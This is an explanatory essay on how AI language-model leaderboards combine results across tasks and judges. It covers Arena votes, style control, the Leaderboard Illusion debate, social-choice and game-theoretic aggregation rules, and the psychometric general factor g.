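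Some of the low correlations must be due to chance, because a subject with few votes has a noisy ranking and the lowest of 53 correlations will look lower than it is. But some of the differences are too large to be due to chance. None of Anthropic's eight Claude systems ranked in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese system, ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 votes and lost 30. Its win rate there was more than eight standard errors above its win rate elsewhere, a gap that chance would not produce even among thousands of combinations of system and subject.

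In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) analyzed ten systems from the same data set and calculated a margin of error for each system's rank. For complex coding prompts, Alibaba's Qwen-Max ranked second, with a 95% interval from first to third, and xAI's Grok-4 ranked last. For creative prompts, Grok-4 ranked first and Qwen-Max ninth, with an interval from fourth to tenth. Grok-4's interval contained only one rank in both cases.

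That reversal depends partly on the statistical method, which gives each prompt tag a fixed effect on each system's rating and adds up the effects. Complex coding combined six tags, but on prompts tagged only as code, Grok-4 ranked fifth, with an interval from third to eighth. Most of the other intervals were wide too, and some systems' ranks hardly changed from tag to tag. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 ranked in the top five for all ten tags, while Amazon's Nova Pro never ranked above seventh. The mix of tasks matters most for specialized systems and for systems whose overall ratings are close.

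The effect of prompt length is less clear. In an older set of about 55,000 votes on five systems, Avelar Menendez and colleagues could confidently rank a version of GPT-4 first on prompts of up to about 240 tokens, or pieces of text. Above 1,127 tokens, every system could have held any of the five ranks, though the systems may still have differed in quality.

Subject labels don't divide Arena's overall rating into separate parts, because a prompt can have several labels at once. A request for code to solve an equation, for example, may count as both coding and mathematics. For this reason, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) avoids treating the categories as separate tasks. But *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) uses them in a simulation that gives each category its own Bradley–Terry ranking and weight in the mixture.

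A narrower set of tasks can give a much more stable ranking. *DashArena* (2026) compares eight systems on 120 tasks that all involve building interactive data dashboards. Giving every task equal weight did not change the order, and giving every topic equal weight swapped only two systems, whose scores were already too close to separate. Removing any one topic left at least 26 of the 28 pairs of systems in the same order. These topics differ in content but require much the same skills, unlike poetry and programming.

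Arena itself now publishes more detailed results. In May 2026, after analyzing more than 250,000 prompts, it introduced new categories for web development and wrote that "aggregated leaderboards obscure key performance differences" (Arena, 2026). In September, it redesigned its overview page to show how systems perform across categories.

### Style, length and the choice of judge

Even within a single subject, people vote for a mix of reasons. Jung and colleagues had two AI systems check the answers to mathematics prompts with a definite solution, and kept the 2,143 votes on which the two checkers agreed. When one answer was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one 74% of the time. When both were right, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time. MiniMax-M1 ranked first in votes on mathematics but fourth in accuracy.

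Presentation probably explains some of these choices, and Arena's style control tries to remove its effect. It adds measurements of each answer's length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log odds (A over B) = r_A − r_B + b × (style of A's answer − style of B's answer)

The number *b*, estimated from the votes, measures how much style affects voters. In practice the formula has several such terms, for features such as length and headings. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, a lead of 70 points, and A usually writes longer answers. If the formula attributes half of the log odds to the extra length, the adjusted lead is 35 points, and we would expect A to win 55% of votes when the answers are equally long.

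Whether the raw or the adjusted rating is more useful depends on the purpose. If better answers need more explanation, adjusting for length may remove credit for some real quality.

A single value of *b* also averages over tasks where people want different things. Jung and colleagues found that, when both systems had solved a mathematics prompt, 50% of the winning answers stood out for being concise and 48% for elaborating. A longer answer may help with one problem and annoy the reader of another, and a single term for length cannot represent both effects.

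Some prompts provide little information about ability. The data set included more than 1,000 simple greetings such as "hi there," and voters picked a winner in 79% of those comparisons. Greetings tend to pull win rates toward 50%, much like the writing votes in the example above. A question about the number of r's in "strawberry" appeared 205 times, which gives extra weight to one small skill.

The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of tasks. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) gives an example from Arena-Hard, which uses a fixed set of difficult prompts and AI judges instead of human voters. Google's Gemini 2.5 won 79% of its comparisons with one judge and 49% with another, which moved it from second place to eighth. The prompts were the same, so the judges must have favored different qualities in the answers.

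### A mixture that changes over time

Arena's mix of prompts has also shifted as its audience has grown. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Mathematics, coding and longer conversations also became more common.

Changes in the mix of questions matter more because Arena retires systems, which then stop receiving votes. A retired system's rating depends on the questions people asked while it was active. A system that is unusually good at Russian may be underrated if it was retired before many Russian speakers started using Arena.

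*The Leaderboard Illusion* uses a simulation of four systems and two kinds of task to demonstrate the problem. B, for example, beat D 90% of the time on one kind and 20% on the other. Early votes came mostly from the first kind of task, and later votes mostly from the second. When D left halfway through, the other three systems finished in a different order than they did when all four stayed. The researchers chose the win rates to show that removing one system can change how the rest compare, so the simulation does not measure how many ranks on Arena are wrong.

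The study found that Arena had in effect retired 205 of 243 public systems by cutting their appearances to almost zero, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena's weighting of votes cannot fully correct for this, because a retired system has no votes on the newer mix of prompts.

### Private testing and unequal sampling

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is better known for its claims that Arena favored large companies. The researchers found that companies could test unreleased versions of their systems on Arena under false names and publish only the best result. They counted 27 such versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with systems on the leaderboard.

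Picking the best of many results raises the expected score even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest score has probably benefited from luck. In the study's simulation, the best of 20 versions scored about 50 points above the average. A summary box elsewhere in the paper reports a larger gain, about 100 points from ten versions. The gain depends on how much the versions' scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 27.

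LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers picked that spread arbitrarily. LMArena estimates that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. It also argues that any larger gain must come from a version that really is better, and that helping companies find their best version is useful.

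The researchers also tested the effect on Arena itself. Two identical copies of one Cohere system scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other systems between them. As LMArena points out, the margins of error overlap, and a 17-point gap could easily be due to chance. Two different versions of a larger Cohere system scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine systems between them. That gap is harder to explain by chance, though the margins are wide there too.

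The two sides are partly describing different effects. LMArena is right that a lucky score fades as votes accumulate, but real differences between versions remain. A version can be better at Arena's mix of tasks without being better in general. A company with 27 candidates can choose the one that best suits Arena's visitors, so the gap between its rating and that of a company with only one candidate may be a poor guide to how their models compare in other uses.

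Unequal sampling gives some companies a similar advantage. Individual systems from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for any system from the startup Reka. Appearing more often does not directly raise a rating, but it lets the company see more of what visitors ask. This can help because questions recur. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

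To estimate how much such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small language model with different shares of Arena data. They then measured each copy's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
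| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena replies that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the results do not show how much a system would gain on the real leaderboard. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but the experiment still shows that training on one mixture of prompts can greatly improve performance on similar prompts without improving it on a different test.

LMArena denies giving anyone preferential treatment. It says that any company may test as many versions as its capacity allows, that it published its testing policy in March 2024, and that it deliberately shows the best systems more often because visitors prefer them. It also promised to mark retired systems clearly. If a company has tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena will label the published score provisional until 2,000 new votes come in.

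### Several orderings within one language model

Mixtures can also arise within a single judge. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven language models to choose between pairs of items. The models picked the funnier of two jokes or which of two people a runaway car should hit, and they answered factual questions about which city had more people and which radioactive isotope had the longer half-life. Each set had 50 items, and every model compared all 1,225 pairs many times. The items receive the ratings and the language model is the voter, so the study concerns the model's choices, not its capability.

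Some of the choices were circular. GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The usual explanation is that the model has a single ordering of whom to sacrifice and makes random errors.

Chawla and colleagues tested this with a condition weaker than additivity. Suppose a model has a single ordering, with A above B and B above C, and independent random errors affect its choices. The gap from A to C is larger than either of the other two, so the model should choose A over C at least as often as A over B or B over C. The earlier 90–90–92 results meet this condition without being additive. The 63–63–63 circle fails it because A beats C only 37% of the time, when it should win at least 63%.

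Small samples sometimes violate the condition by chance, so the researchers estimated how large the violations would be from chance alone. They ranked the items by average win rate and fitted a curve that predicts the probability of choosing one item over another from the difference between their averages. The curve could have any shape as long as it never fell as the difference grew. They used it to simulate 1,000 sets of choices. For every model and task, the real violations were larger than chance could plausibly explain, even when the wording of the question and the order of the options stayed fixed.

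This rules out a single ordering with independent errors, to the extent that average win rates are a good guide to the underlying scores. But a statistically clear violation can be tiny. The excess averaged 0.02 percentage points per group of three for one of the Qwen models on city populations, compared with about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

The researchers then fitted a mixture Bradley–Terry model, in which the language model first picks one of up to five orderings at random and then chooses according to that ordering's ratings:

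P(A over B) = sum over orderings of [share of the ordering × P(A over B under that ordering)]

They also allowed for some choices being made at random, with even odds. To check that the mixture was not just fitting noise, they hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture usually predicted the hidden pairs at least as well as a single set of ratings, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives.

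Human answers to the same car dilemmas also fitted a mixture. In the largest part, with 59% of the weight, people spared children and pregnant women. In another, with 26%, they spared doctors, executives and people who obeyed the law. An average over everyone would hide this disagreement. Mixtures on factual questions must have a different cause, because cities have only one correct order by population. One ordering fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third among the 50 cities, and another ranked it 41st. These orderings seem to reflect confusion about Denver rather than two sets of values.

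The fitted orderings may not correspond to anything distinct inside the models. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit needed only one ordering, even though the earlier test had rejected a single ordering, so something other than a mixture must explain those violations. In two other cases the fit used nearly all five available orderings, and in trials on artificial data the method became less accurate with five. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated errors could produce the same pattern. As with Arena's votes, the choices can show that one ordering is not enough without identifying the cause.

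## Rules for combining results across tasks

Changing the mix of tasks can reorder the systems, so whoever publishes an overall ranking has to decide how much each task counts. A rule that combined results without anyone choosing weights would avoid this problem. Voting theorists have long looked for an ideal rule for elections, which are closely analogous. Tasks correspond to voters, systems to candidates, and the results on each task to one voter's ranking.

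### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least two voters and three candidates, no rule based only on the voters' rankings can meet five conditions at once. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, applied the theorem to AI. In terms of tasks and systems, the conditions are:

- The rule works for every possible combination of task rankings.
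- It always puts the systems in one consistent order, without circles.
- If every task ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each task orders those two, so other systems make no difference.
- No single task decides the overall ranking regardless of the others.

Every rule has to give up at least one of these.

| Rule | Condition it gives up |
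|---|---|
| Follow one task and ignore the rest | No single task decides |
| Rank A above B if more tasks favor A | One consistent order |
| Give points for rank, or average each system's win rates | Other systems make no difference |
| Use majorities, but only where the task rankings fit certain patterns | Works for every combination |

Comparing each pair by majority seems the fairest, but it produces a circle in the earlier example of coding, writing and mathematics.

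Adding up points for each system's rank on each task always produces an overall order. Suppose the best of three systems on a task gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets 0. The systems finish in the order A, B, C on three tasks and B, C, A on two.

| | Points from three tasks | Points from two tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

B wins by 7 points to 6. Without C, A beats B by three tasks to two. C is worse than B on all five tasks, so nobody would choose it, but including it changes the winner. This happens because C ranks between B and A on the two tasks where B wins, which makes B's lead over A 2 points on each of those tasks instead of 1.

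Bradley–Terry ratings have the same weakness, because when every pair of systems is compared equally often, they rank systems by average win rate, which gives the same order as points for rank. Fitted to these five tasks, they put B 53 rating points above A, but if C is removed, they put A 70 points above B.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found such reversals in real data. They treated criteria such as accuracy, speed and brevity as voters ranking older language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. In world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third of 15 systems and GPT-3.5 fifth. Then they added a Llama 2 system that was less accurate than all the others, faster than Claude and slower than GPT-3.5. Claude dropped one place on speed while GPT-3.5 kept its place, and GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude overall. They found reversals like this in 44 subjects and circular majorities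 in 51. They were searching for such cases, so these counts do not show how often an ordinary new entrant would cause one.

Circles are much rarer when the criteria's rankings have some structure. For example, suppose the systems can be lined up, perhaps from small to large, so that each criterion has a favorite spot on the line and ranks systems lower the further they are from it. With an odd number of criteria, majorities then never form a circle. Across many small groups of systems, Gordienko and colleagues found that majorities gave a consistent order in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The figure was 100% with three measures of accuracy, but 81% with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Majority comparison is therefore least likely to produce a circle when the criteria largely agree, but the choice of rule also matters least in that case.

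### Using the sizes of scores

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone. An average of scores also uses the size of each lead. If A averages 60% and B averages 55%, adding a third system cannot change their order, because neither average depends on it.

Different benchmarks use different units, so averaging their scores requires a common scale, and choosing that scale has the same effect as choosing weights. Suppose system A leads system B by 10 percentage points on a coding test, B leads A by 300 Elo points on office work, and the two tests count equally. If 2,000 Elo points count as 100 percentage points, B's lead is worth 15 points and B comes first. If 4,000 Elo points do, B's lead is worth 7.5 points and A comes first.

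The testing company Artificial Analysis faces this choice in its Intelligence Index, a capability index that buyers and developers often cite. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists these components for version 5.0.1:

| Category (25% each) | Benchmark | What systems do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce files for long business projects | 15% |
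| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out tasks across business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode | Change code in open-source projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench | Complete tasks on a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Complete scientific tasks on a command line | 15% |
| | CritPt | Solve problems with exact answers | 10% |
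| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts (10%) without making them up (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer hard questions | 10% |

Even with four equal shares, the weight of each kind of task depends on how the company drew the categories. If it had split coding into two categories and given all five equal weight, coding would count for 40% instead of 25%.

AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, while the other benchmarks produce percentages. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A lead of 100 Elo points adds 5 percentage points on this component, or 0.75 points on the index. A system would have to complete about five more of Terminal-Bench's 66 tasks to gain as much. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the lead's effect on the index, as would raising the weight of AA-Briefcase from 15% to 30%. The company says it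 may change the Elo range as systems improve.

Scoring rules affect the weights too. GDP.pdf gives credit for an answer only if it meets every criterion, and tasks have about 13 criteria each. If failures were independent, a system that met 95% of criteria would pass 51% of tasks and one that met 90% would pass 25%, so a 5-point gap would become a 26-point gap. A benchmark on which all systems score about the same has little influence on how the systems rank, whatever its official weight.

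Some indexes set their scale from the results, so adding systems can change how the others rank, a problem that averaging was supposed to solve. AgentBench, a test of language models as agents, divides each task's scores by the average score on that task, according to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*. Adding systems that are bad at one task lowers that task's average and so raises its weight, which can reorder the existing systems. Artificial Analysis avoids this by using a fixed range and freezing each system's Elo rating when it joins the index.

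Scores on the Artificial Analysis index can change when the company revises it. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first on version 4.1, with 60 points. In August, a minor update replaced the AI graders, which raised scores slightly but left the rankings largely the same (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Raschka, who republishes the scores, warns that a difference in scores between versions may come from the tests as well as the systems.

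Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for particular professions, which weight each capability by how often real tasks in the field require it, according to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*. AA-Briefcase counts for 30% of the finance and accounting index, twice its share of the general index. The profession-specific weights are easier to justify because they refer to a particular use, whereas "general intelligence" has no defined list of tasks to count.

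### Diversity against stability

How much the weights matter depends on how much the tasks disagree. Zhang and Hardt measured disagreement with a statistic based on each system's total rank across all tasks:

diversity = 1 − 12 × S / (n² × (m³ − m))

Here *n* is the number of tasks, *m* is the number of systems, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each system's total rank and the average total. Diversity is 0 when the systems rank the same on every task, because the totals are then as far apart as possible, and it is close to 1 when the rankings are random. In the five-task example, the ranks add up to 9 for A, 8 for B and 13 for C. The average is 10, so *S* is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, and diversity is 0.72.

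They then measured how much the ranking could be altered by changes that should be irrelevant. For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of the correct answers with random ones. Making 80% of a task's answers random shrinks every gap between systems to a fifth of its size, which amounts to cutting the task's weight to a fifth, but the order on that task should stay the same. They searched by computer for the combination of such changes that altered the overall ranking most.

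| Benchmark | Diversity | Share of pairs that changed order | Largest move, as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Across the benchmarks tested, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of system pairs that changed order and 0.77 with the largest change in any system's rank. Part of this relationship is logically necessary, because no set of positive weights can change the order if every task ranks the systems identically. But it took surprisingly little reweighting to change the order. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, even when every task kept at least half of its correct answers, one of the 100 systems could move about 45 places.

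The experiment on benchmarks that use average win rates took the top fifth of the systems and searched for weaker systems whose addition would reorder them. The correlations were lower, at 0.61 and 0.50. On more than half of the eleven benchmarks, some system moved at least half the length of the list. However, several of these benchmarks had only 26 systems, so the list was about five systems long and half its length was two places. Both experiments looked for the worst case, and ordinary changes would reorder the systems less.

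Zhang and Hardt's work led to *BenchBench* (2024), a software package from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that applies their measures to other benchmarks. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of record performance, lists the exact relationship between the variety of tasks and the stability of rankings as an open problem.

Rules also differ in how easily a developer can manipulate them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train a system on to take first place. On a set of 24 tasks with 4,507 systems, the median was 22 tasks under average win rate, 13 under average score, and 12 under either median score or pairwise majority. Under the last two rules, winning half of the tasks is roughly enough. Under average win rate, the leader is near the top on almost every task, so a challenger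 has to be too. The calculation assumes that training on one task does not help with any other, so it probably overstates the work cheating would take. Still, it gives a reason to accept average win rate even though the results depend on which other systems are entered.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging as a remedy for duplicates. It calculates the task weights from a game, so no person has to set them. Given a table of scores, one player picks a system and wants a high score, while an opponent picks a task and wants a low one. Each player can assign probabilities to several options instead of picking just one. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own probabilities. The opponent's probabilities become the task weights, and each system's rating is its average score under those weights. If there are several equilibria,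 the method uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly.

| | Coding | Writing | Plain average | Average with writing included twice | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 53.3 | 56 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 55 | 56.7 | 56 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 45 | 46.7 | 46 |

In this example, the opponent puts 40% on coding and 60% on writing. If the opponent put more on coding, the first player could score above 56 by picking A, and if the opponent put more on writing, the first player could do so by picking B.

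Adding a second copy of the writing task puts B ahead of A in the plain average. The Nash averages stay the same, because the copy gives the opponent no new way to lower anyone's score. The two copies share the 60%. Copying a system makes no difference either, for the same reason, so a tester could, in principle, include every available task without worrying about duplicates.

The main objections come from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, which tried the method on eight programs playing 54 Atari games. With raw scores, the opponent put all its weight on a skiing game, where scores are large negative numbers. The method therefore still needs a common scale. When scores in every game were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, only four games received any weight, and four programs tied for first. Such ties are typical because every system the first player uses in equilibrium must have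 the same rating.

The weights also depended on which participants were included. After human scores and a program that played at random were added, four games again received all the weight, but only one of them had received weight before. On AgentBench, only two of the eight tasks received weight. Online shopping, the only task where GPT-4 did not come first, received 86.5%, so GPT-4 tied with the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo.

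These results follow from the opponent's aim of making the best systems look as bad as possible. That aim may suit a safety test, where the worst case matters, but few people choose an assistant by how it performs on its weakest tasks.

### Ratings from three-player games

Later methods rate systems using different games. In *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025), two players each pick a system and a third picks a task. The first player receives the difference between the two systems' scores on that task, and the second receives the negative of that amount. The third receives the size of the difference, so it favors tasks that separate the chosen systems rather than the hardest tasks.

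The solution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It works as if a referee drew two systems and a task from a known set of probabilities and told each player what to pick. In equilibrium, no player would do better on average by ignoring the referee and always making the same choice. A system's rating is what a player would gain on average by always picking it instead of following the referee. Ratings are therefore never above zero, and the best systems have ratings closest to zero.

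Many equilibria are possible, so the method selects ratings in stages. It first finds the probabilities that minimize the largest gain from any fixed choice. It then holds constant the ratings of the choices that reach this limit and repeats the process for the rest. A copy of a task or system adds a condition identical to an existing one, so it cannot change the ratings.

Marris and colleagues tested this method on LiveBench, using results for 18 tasks from August 2024. Four systems tied for first: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each had a different strength. For example, Claude's was writing code and Gemini's was summarizing. The tie makes sense if there is no reason to prefer one strength to another, but a buyer who needs code has reason to prefer strength in coding. The method also uses the sizes of score differences, so stretching one task's scale could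 still change the result.

In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) applied a similar game to 17 systems and the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the top system, did badly. With 250 copies added, Gemini fell well down the Elo ranking but stayed first in the equilibrium rankings. Gemini also judged all the answers, so its first place is weak evidence of its quality, but the comparison of the two methods is still useful. Liu and colleagues noted that a small share of the prompts largely determined the equilibrium ratings, as in the Atari example.

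Ignoring copies of a task is an advantage when someone submits the same prompt 250 times to lower a rival's rating. But if 250 people independently ask for the same thing, the repetition shows what people want, and a method that ignores it discards useful information.

### Voting rules that keep every task

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* treats each task as a voter whose ballot ranks the systems by that task's own measure. The tasks therefore don't need a common scale, and the tester chooses a voting rule for its properties. One desirable property is that a system that beats each rival on most tasks should come first. Another is that if two separate sets of tasks have the same winner, the combined set should have that winner too. No rule that always gives a definite result has both properties, and rules that award points for rank have only the second.

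The researchers favor maximal lotteries, which have both because they return probabilities. For each pair of systems, the method subtracts the number of tasks that favor one from the number that favor the other. In a hypothetical game, two players each pick a system, and the player whose system wins more tasks receives that margin. The method returns the probabilities with which the players pick each system at equilibrium. In the five-task example, A beats each rival by three tasks to two, so it receives 100%, whether or not C takes part. In the circle of coding, writing and mathematics, each system receives a third. To get a full ranking, the researchers remove the winners and repeat the process. Arrow's theorem then applies again, and a new entrant can reverse the order of two others.

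On the Atari data, maximal lotteries and eight other voting rules all ranked a program called Rainbow first, and their rankings differed only in where they placed one program. They agreed this closely even though the order of the programs was different in each of the 54 games. The choice of rule can therefore matter little if one system is clearly ahead, even when different tasks produce different rankings.

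The researchers also tested how well each method predicted results, using 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. They ranked the players from most of the games and compared the rankings with the results of the rest. Copeland's rule, which compares each pair of players by majority and counts how many rivals each player beats, made smaller errors than Elo, while awarding points for rank made larger errors than Elo.

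Voting discards the size of each lead, so a system that narrowly wins three tasks can beat one that wins two by a wide margin. It also protects against copies of systems, but a task that appears twice gets two votes. The researchers chose this so that a tester can give important tasks more votes. The tester still has to decide which tasks are important, and giving each task one vote is also a decision to weight them equally.

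## What a general factor in human test scores does and does not show

The choice of weights matters less when the same competitors do well on most tasks, and human test scores show this pattern to a surprising extent. People with large vocabularies also tend to do better than average at arithmetic, memory tests and visual puzzles. Psychologists have known this for more than a century, but they still disagree about the reason. Some think a single general ability contributes to every score, while others have shown that many separate abilities could produce the same pattern. The dispute also matters for AI, because researchers now apply the same statistics to AI systems' benchmark scores.

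### Correlation and the positive manifold

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. To calculate it, researchers express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the test's average, multiply each person's two scores, and average the products. It is 1 if the two sets agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are exactly opposite. If two tests correlate at 0.3, people who score one standard deviation above average on the first will typically score 0.3 standard deviations above average on the second.

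In *General Intelligence* (1904), Charles Spearman compared boys at a preparatory school on four academic subjects, musical talent, and the ability to tell apart notes of nearly the same pitch.

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
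| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold. The main pitch results came from only 22 boys, but later researchers have found the same pattern in much larger groups and with many other tests.

### Extracting a general factor

The simplest way to summarize such a table is to look for the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variance as possible. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. If K tests all correlate at r, symmetry gives them equal weights, and the calculation is short. Each standardized score has a variance of 1, so the total variance is K. The plain sum of the scores has a variance of K + K(K − 1)r, because each test adds 1 and each test's link with each of the others adds r. Scaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1 divides this by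 K. The first component's share of the total is therefore:

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.3, the first principal component captures 3.7/10, or 37%, of the variance in standardized scores. Each of the other nine components captures 7%. If the tests were unrelated, each of the ten components would capture 10%.

Unequal correlations lead to unequal weights, but if all the correlations are positive, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that the first component has a positive weight on every test. Finding such a component therefore adds nothing to the discovery that the correlations are positive. In Spearman's table, the first component captures 68% of the variance, and its correlations with the six measures range from 0.72 for music to 0.94 for classics.

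A factor model makes a stronger claim. It treats each score as the sum of a common factor and something specific to that test, so that two tests correlate only because both depend on the factor. A test's correlation with the factor is its loading, and the model requires that:

correlation between A and B = loading of A × loading of B

If a single factor explains the correlations among school subjects and other tests, the ratio of the classics correlation to the English correlation should be the same for every third subject. This can fail even when every correlation is positive. In Spearman's table the ratio is 1.24 for French, 1.22 for pitch and 1.24 for music, but 1.09 for mathematics. Spearman considered the overall regularity far too close to be chance and attributed the correlations to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)." Psychologists now call the general factor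 *g*.

Spearman also corrected for errors of measurement, which make correlations look weaker than they are. To check the correction, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at 0.52, while the man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36 gives about 1, which is correct because both were aiming at the same bands. Spearman then applied the correction to data from a village school and found a correlation of about 1 between what the ratings of intelligence had in common and what the tests of the senses had in common. But the correction treated differences between the senses as error, so this result applies only to what the senses share.

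### One ability, several, or a hierarchy

Spearman came to think of *g* as a kind of mental energy. Arthur Jensen, its best-known modern defender, suggested that it was the speed or efficiency of the brain. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a pseudonymous 2013 essay defending *g*, quotes Jensen's comparison with two electric motors running off one battery. The motors have no parts in common, but both slow down as the battery runs low.

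Researchers soon found that one factor could not explain the correlations among larger sets of tests. In 1938, Louis Thurstone proposed seven separate abilities, including verbal comprehension, spatial visualization, memory and reasoning. Suppose two verbal tests correlate at 0.6, as do two spatial tests, and each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at 0.3. A single factor would need a loading of 0.77 on every test to explain the 0.6s, but then the verbal and spatial tests would also have to correlate at 0.6. Two abilities, verbal and spatial, explain all the correlations exactly if they correlate with each other at 0.5.

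A general factor with two narrower factors beneath it fits these numbers equally well. Each test gets 30% of its variance from the general factor, 30% from the verbal or spatial factor, and 40% from sources unique to that test. Two verbal tests or two spatial tests share 60% of their variance, while a verbal test and a spatial test share 30%. The correlations cannot show which description is right, but they rule out completely independent abilities. Spearman and Hans Eysenck made this point about Thurstone's data in 1939, and Thurstone later accepted that a hierarchy might be the best description.

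John Carroll developed the hierarchy most fully, with *g* at the top, broad abilities below it and narrow ones at the bottom. In Carroll's reanalysis of one battery of 29 tests, the general factor accounted for 59% of the variance that the tests shared, even though the battery's designers had wanted to measure nine broad abilities and had paid little attention to *g*. By 2004 there was "wide consensus" on a hierarchy of this kind, according to the *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004). Agreement on how to describe the correlations does not establish what causes them.

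### Many small abilities

Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to show that the pattern of correlations Spearman attributed to a general ability can arise without one. Thomson and his students threw 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary boys and added them up in different combinations to make scores on ten "tests." Some dice counted toward several tests, but none toward more than five. The scores still passed Spearman's check for a general factor. Thomson calculated that it would take more than 1,000 people to distinguish these correlations from ones produced by a real general factor.

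Thomson had chosen the combinations of dice deliberately, but random combinations work too. Suppose people have 1,000 small, independent abilities, and each test adds up 500 of them chosen at random. Two tests will have about 250 abilities in common. When all the abilities vary equally, the correlation is the number shared divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

250 / √(500 × 500) = 0.5

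More generally, if one test uses a share p of the abilities and another uses a share q, their scores correlate at about √p × √q. A single factor with loadings of √p and √q would produce the same correlation, so one factor fits. In the example each loading is 0.71, which is also each test's correlation with the sum of all 1,000 abilities. The factor therefore measures a person's total, which is real but does not cause any of the abilities that make it up.

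In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) objects that this only restates Spearman's theory, because small abilities that can each help with any test are already pieces of general ability. Tredoux is right that the formulas are the same, but the two theories predict different effects when an ability is lost. Losing one of 1,000 small abilities would slightly lower scores on about half the tests, whereas a loss of general ability would lower scores on all of them.

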